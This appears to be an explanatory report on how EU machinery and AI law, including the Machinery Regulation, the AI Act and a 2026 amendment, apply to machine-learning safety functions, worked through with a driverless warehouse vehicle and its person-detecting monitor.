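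According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 contains guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The series applies to all AI but goes into detail on machine learning. ISO/IEC has assigned it to a joint group from its AI committee and IEC's functional safety committee. The joint group matters because the two fields have different ideas of good evidence.

ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft in spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April. Committee drafts can change considerably, so a manufacturer who designs a monitor around one may have to revise the safety case.

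### Who has to assess a machine?

In the European Union, manufacturers have to meet essential health and safety requirements before they sell a machine. Following a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, allows them to presume that they meet the requirements it covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out these requirements and the procedures for checking them. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. (Some older summaries give 14 January, which a corrigendum changed.)

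For most machines, manufacturers carry out the assessment themselves. For others, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task. Annex I of the regulation determines which procedure applies:

| Product | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Not in Annex I | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
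| Annex I, Part A | Always a notified body |

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in systems.

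Software can be a safety component if its manufacturer sells it separately to perform a safety function. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A program that slows a vehicle near people performs such a function, whether it runs on a separate device or on the vehicle's main computer.

A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition. Two of these conditions fit learned monitors well: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technology. The Commission can move categories between the two parts, so it could move learned monitors to Part B if suitable standards appear and the other conditions no longer apply.

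### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". A monitor that keeps changing its weights in service clearly has it. Most networks in machines have fixed weights after training, and it is disputed whether these networks have it too.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that frozen networks count too. Intertek, a testing and certification company, reasons that a trained network poses a risk because the way it acquired its behaviour makes it hard to predict, and freezing the weights doesn't change that. The experiments on monitors support this part of the argument, since networks with fixed weights made many errors that their monitors missed.

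If Morikawa and Matsubara are right that functional safety standards don't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service, a narrow reading would probably apply compulsory assessment mainly to products the standards already rule out. This is another reason to include frozen networks.

The wording suggests that not every trained network is self-evolving, because the categories refer to both machine learning and self-evolving behaviour. If every trained network were self-evolving, the lawmakers could have left out "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek argues that a frozen network can respond to patterns it was not trained on. But a laser scanner also responds correctly to untested distances, and nobody would call its behaviour self-evolving. Intertek cites unnamed expert interpretations, and it sells assessment services, so it benefits from a broad reading.

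Manufacturers have complained about the uncertainty. *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, describes how four industry associations asked to postpone the two categories. One of the four represents makers of material handling equipment, such as the warehouse vehicle. The associations wanted at least 24 months after the final interpretation, because they could not choose an architecture without knowing which rules would apply. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025, arguing that assessment by a notified body is crucial for machines that use AI as a safety function. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason.

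The European Commission's guide to the regulation may help. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that an expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and the explanations for autonomous mobile machines were also unfinished. Even the finished guide would not be binding, as the Commission confirmed at its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), and a court could still read the regulation differently.

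On the technical evidence, frozen monitors need outside assessment as much as lawmakers seem to have thought learning monitors do. It is unsettled whether the law's current wording requires this, and until an authority decides, a manufacturer that assesses a frozen monitor without an outside assessor takes a legal risk.

### How the AI Act now applies to machinery

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Annex I lists product laws in two sections. Manufacturers of products under Section A must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply directly, and the high-risk requirements apply through the product law.

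The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B with effect from 27 July 2026, to avoid overlapping rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an account by a French occupational risk organisation, manufacturers should not in principle need one assessment under the AI Act for an AI component and another for the machine.

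The requirements for high-risk AI still have to reach machinery. The Commission must add them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by the legislation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The European Union specifies which parts of the Act they have to reflect. For a trained person detector, the result might look like this:

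| Subject in the AI Act | Possible task for the manufacturer |
| --- | --- |
| Risk management | Work out how missed people could be injured, and test the countermeasures |
| Data governance | Show that the training and test images suit the warehouses where the vehicle will drive |
| Documentation and logs | Record the detector's version, its outputs and its alarms |
| Information and human oversight | Explain the detector's limits, and let people stop the vehicle |
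| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | State the error rates, and protect the detector against disturbances and attacks |
| Quality management | Control changes such as retraining |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports | Search for missed people in service, and report serious incidents |

This covers much of the evidence that an assessor would want. But the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no figure for how many people a detector may miss. Some subjects also need adapting. A person can't approve each braking decision in the fraction of a second a vehicle has to react, so human oversight has to mean something like an emergency stop or the power to take a vehicle out of service. EUROGIP similarly expects the effect to depend on how the delegated acts adapt the requirements to machinery.

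Until harmonised AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those developed for the AI Act. But those standards are delayed, which is one reason the European Union gives for postponing the Act's high-risk rules. For about a year and a half from January 2027, notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety components without detailed legal requirements or a suitable standard.

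The general safety requirements apply in full during this time. The European Commission is reviewing around 670 existing machinery standards for use under the new regulation. It plans to restrict what some of them cover, particularly where the regulation has new requirements, such as those on AI. Following an existing standard may therefore not be enough for the AI part of a machine.

### When is a machine's AI high-risk?

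As adopted in 2024, Article 6(1) of the AI Act classes a safety component as high-risk only if the product law requires a third party to assess the product. For machinery, this can depend on whether a frozen network counts as "self-evolving", which is disputed because the phrase is undefined. If a frozen detector built into a vehicle doesn't count, it needs no notified body. It then isn't high-risk under this article either, so the requirements due in 2028 would not apply to it.

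The 2026 amendment also changed the Act's definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance. A component can also qualify as a safety component if its failure endangers people, so a manufacturer can't avoid the definition just by describing a person detector as a traffic optimisation tool.

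The Commission issued *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) in May, before the amendment. The guidelines give a general method for classifying systems but no complete list of high-risk ones. Guidance for individual sectors may follow.

IBF Solutions points out that AI in a machine can also be high-risk for reasons unrelated to machinery. If the warehouse vehicle's cameras also rated how fast employees worked, the AI Act's rules on employment could apply, and the vehicle's safety assessment would not cover that use.

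### The warehouse vehicle with a conventional monitor

Suppose a neural network drives a driverless warehouse truck, and a scanner with its own logic unit stops the truck in front of obstacles. The scanner performs the safety function and contains no trained parts. Such trucks are not in Annex I, so the manufacturer can assess the vehicle without a notified body.

If the vehicle manufacturer buys the scanner, the scanner's maker is responsible for assessing it as a safety component. Part B includes protective devices that detect people, so the maker can do the assessment alone only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The vehicle manufacturer must then show that the scanner, logic and brakes together reach the required performance level and that the vehicle stops in time.

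This holds only if the manufacturer doesn't rely on the network for protection. If the risk assessment assumes that the network always slows the machine near people, and the manufacturer uses this to justify a shorter scanner range, the network helps to reduce the risk and arguably performs a safety function itself. The manufacturer should therefore calculate the scanner's range for the worst command the network could give.

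Annex III of the Machinery Regulation can also apply to the driving network, because its requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy are not limited to safety functions. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and area of movement. Whether this covers a frozen driving network depends on the undefined phrase "self-evolving behaviour". A sensible manufacturer would meet the requirement anyway, for example by having a conventional position check stop the vehicle at the edge of its permitted area.

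### The warehouse vehicle with a learned monitor

Now suppose the vehicle also relies on the trained person detector to slow down near people, so that the detector performs a safety function too. The required assessment depends on whether the detector keeps learning and who sells it:

| Detector | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps learning in service | Notified body | Notified body |
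| Frozen, built in by the vehicle's manufacturer | Notified body, for the detector system only | Manufacturer |
| Frozen, sold separately as a protective device | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |

The last row matters because no harmonised AI standards exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. A supplier of a separate frozen detector will therefore probably need a notified body whichever reading is right. A manufacturer that builds an identical detector into its own vehicle might not need one, even though both detectors find people equally well.

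If a notified body is necessary, the manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. The notified body can examine one representative vehicle, after which the manufacturer ensures that the others match it. It can instead assess the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each vehicle individually. Matching is easy to verify for a frozen network, since a checksum shows whether two vehicles have the same weights. If detectors keep learning after delivery, their weights soon differ, and examining one vehicle provides less and less evidence about the others.

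Manufacturers with certificates under the old Directive don't always have to repeat the full certification. According to the European Commission, those certificates remain valid until they expire, and a supplementary certificate can cover just the new AI or cybersecurity requirements. This would suit a manufacturer that adds a learned detector to a vehicle without changing its brakes or guards.

### Retraining after the vehicle is sold

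When a manufacturer installs new network weights on vehicles already in service, the European Union counts the change as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain additional protective measures necessary. Anyone who makes such a modification takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected machine.

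Retraining that the manufacturer planned falls outside this definition, even if it affects safety. Engineers therefore need their own rule for when to repeat tests. For example, Terrosi and colleagues recommend assessing the controller and the monitor together after every change. Engineers also have to check the terms of any certificate, since it applies to the version the notified body examined.

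### Aircraft and road vehicles

The Machinery Regulation generally excludes aircraft and road vehicles, which have their own approval systems. Under these systems, an authority normally has to approve each type of aircraft or vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it for ordinary use. A conventional monitor can spare the manufacturer of a warehouse vehicle an outside assessment. For a car or an airliner, it can simplify the evidence, but the authority still reviews the design.

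The 2026 amendment changed seven articles of the EU's basic aviation law. When the Commission adopts rules under those articles for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The wording is stronger for machinery, where the new rules must reflect those requirements and apply by a fixed date.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has published guidance on machine learning, including a concept paper in 2024. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have a joint project, ARP6983/ED-324, on how to develop and approve aeronautical products that contain machine learning. The project addresses the learned component, while ASTM F3269 concerns the trusted parts around such a component.

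In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers AI components throughout their development and use, including their data, and supplements the automotive standards on functional safety and on the safety of the intended functionality. It is a publicly available specification, which is a step short of a full international standard. Developers of a learned monitor for a warehouse vehicle could use its methods, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.
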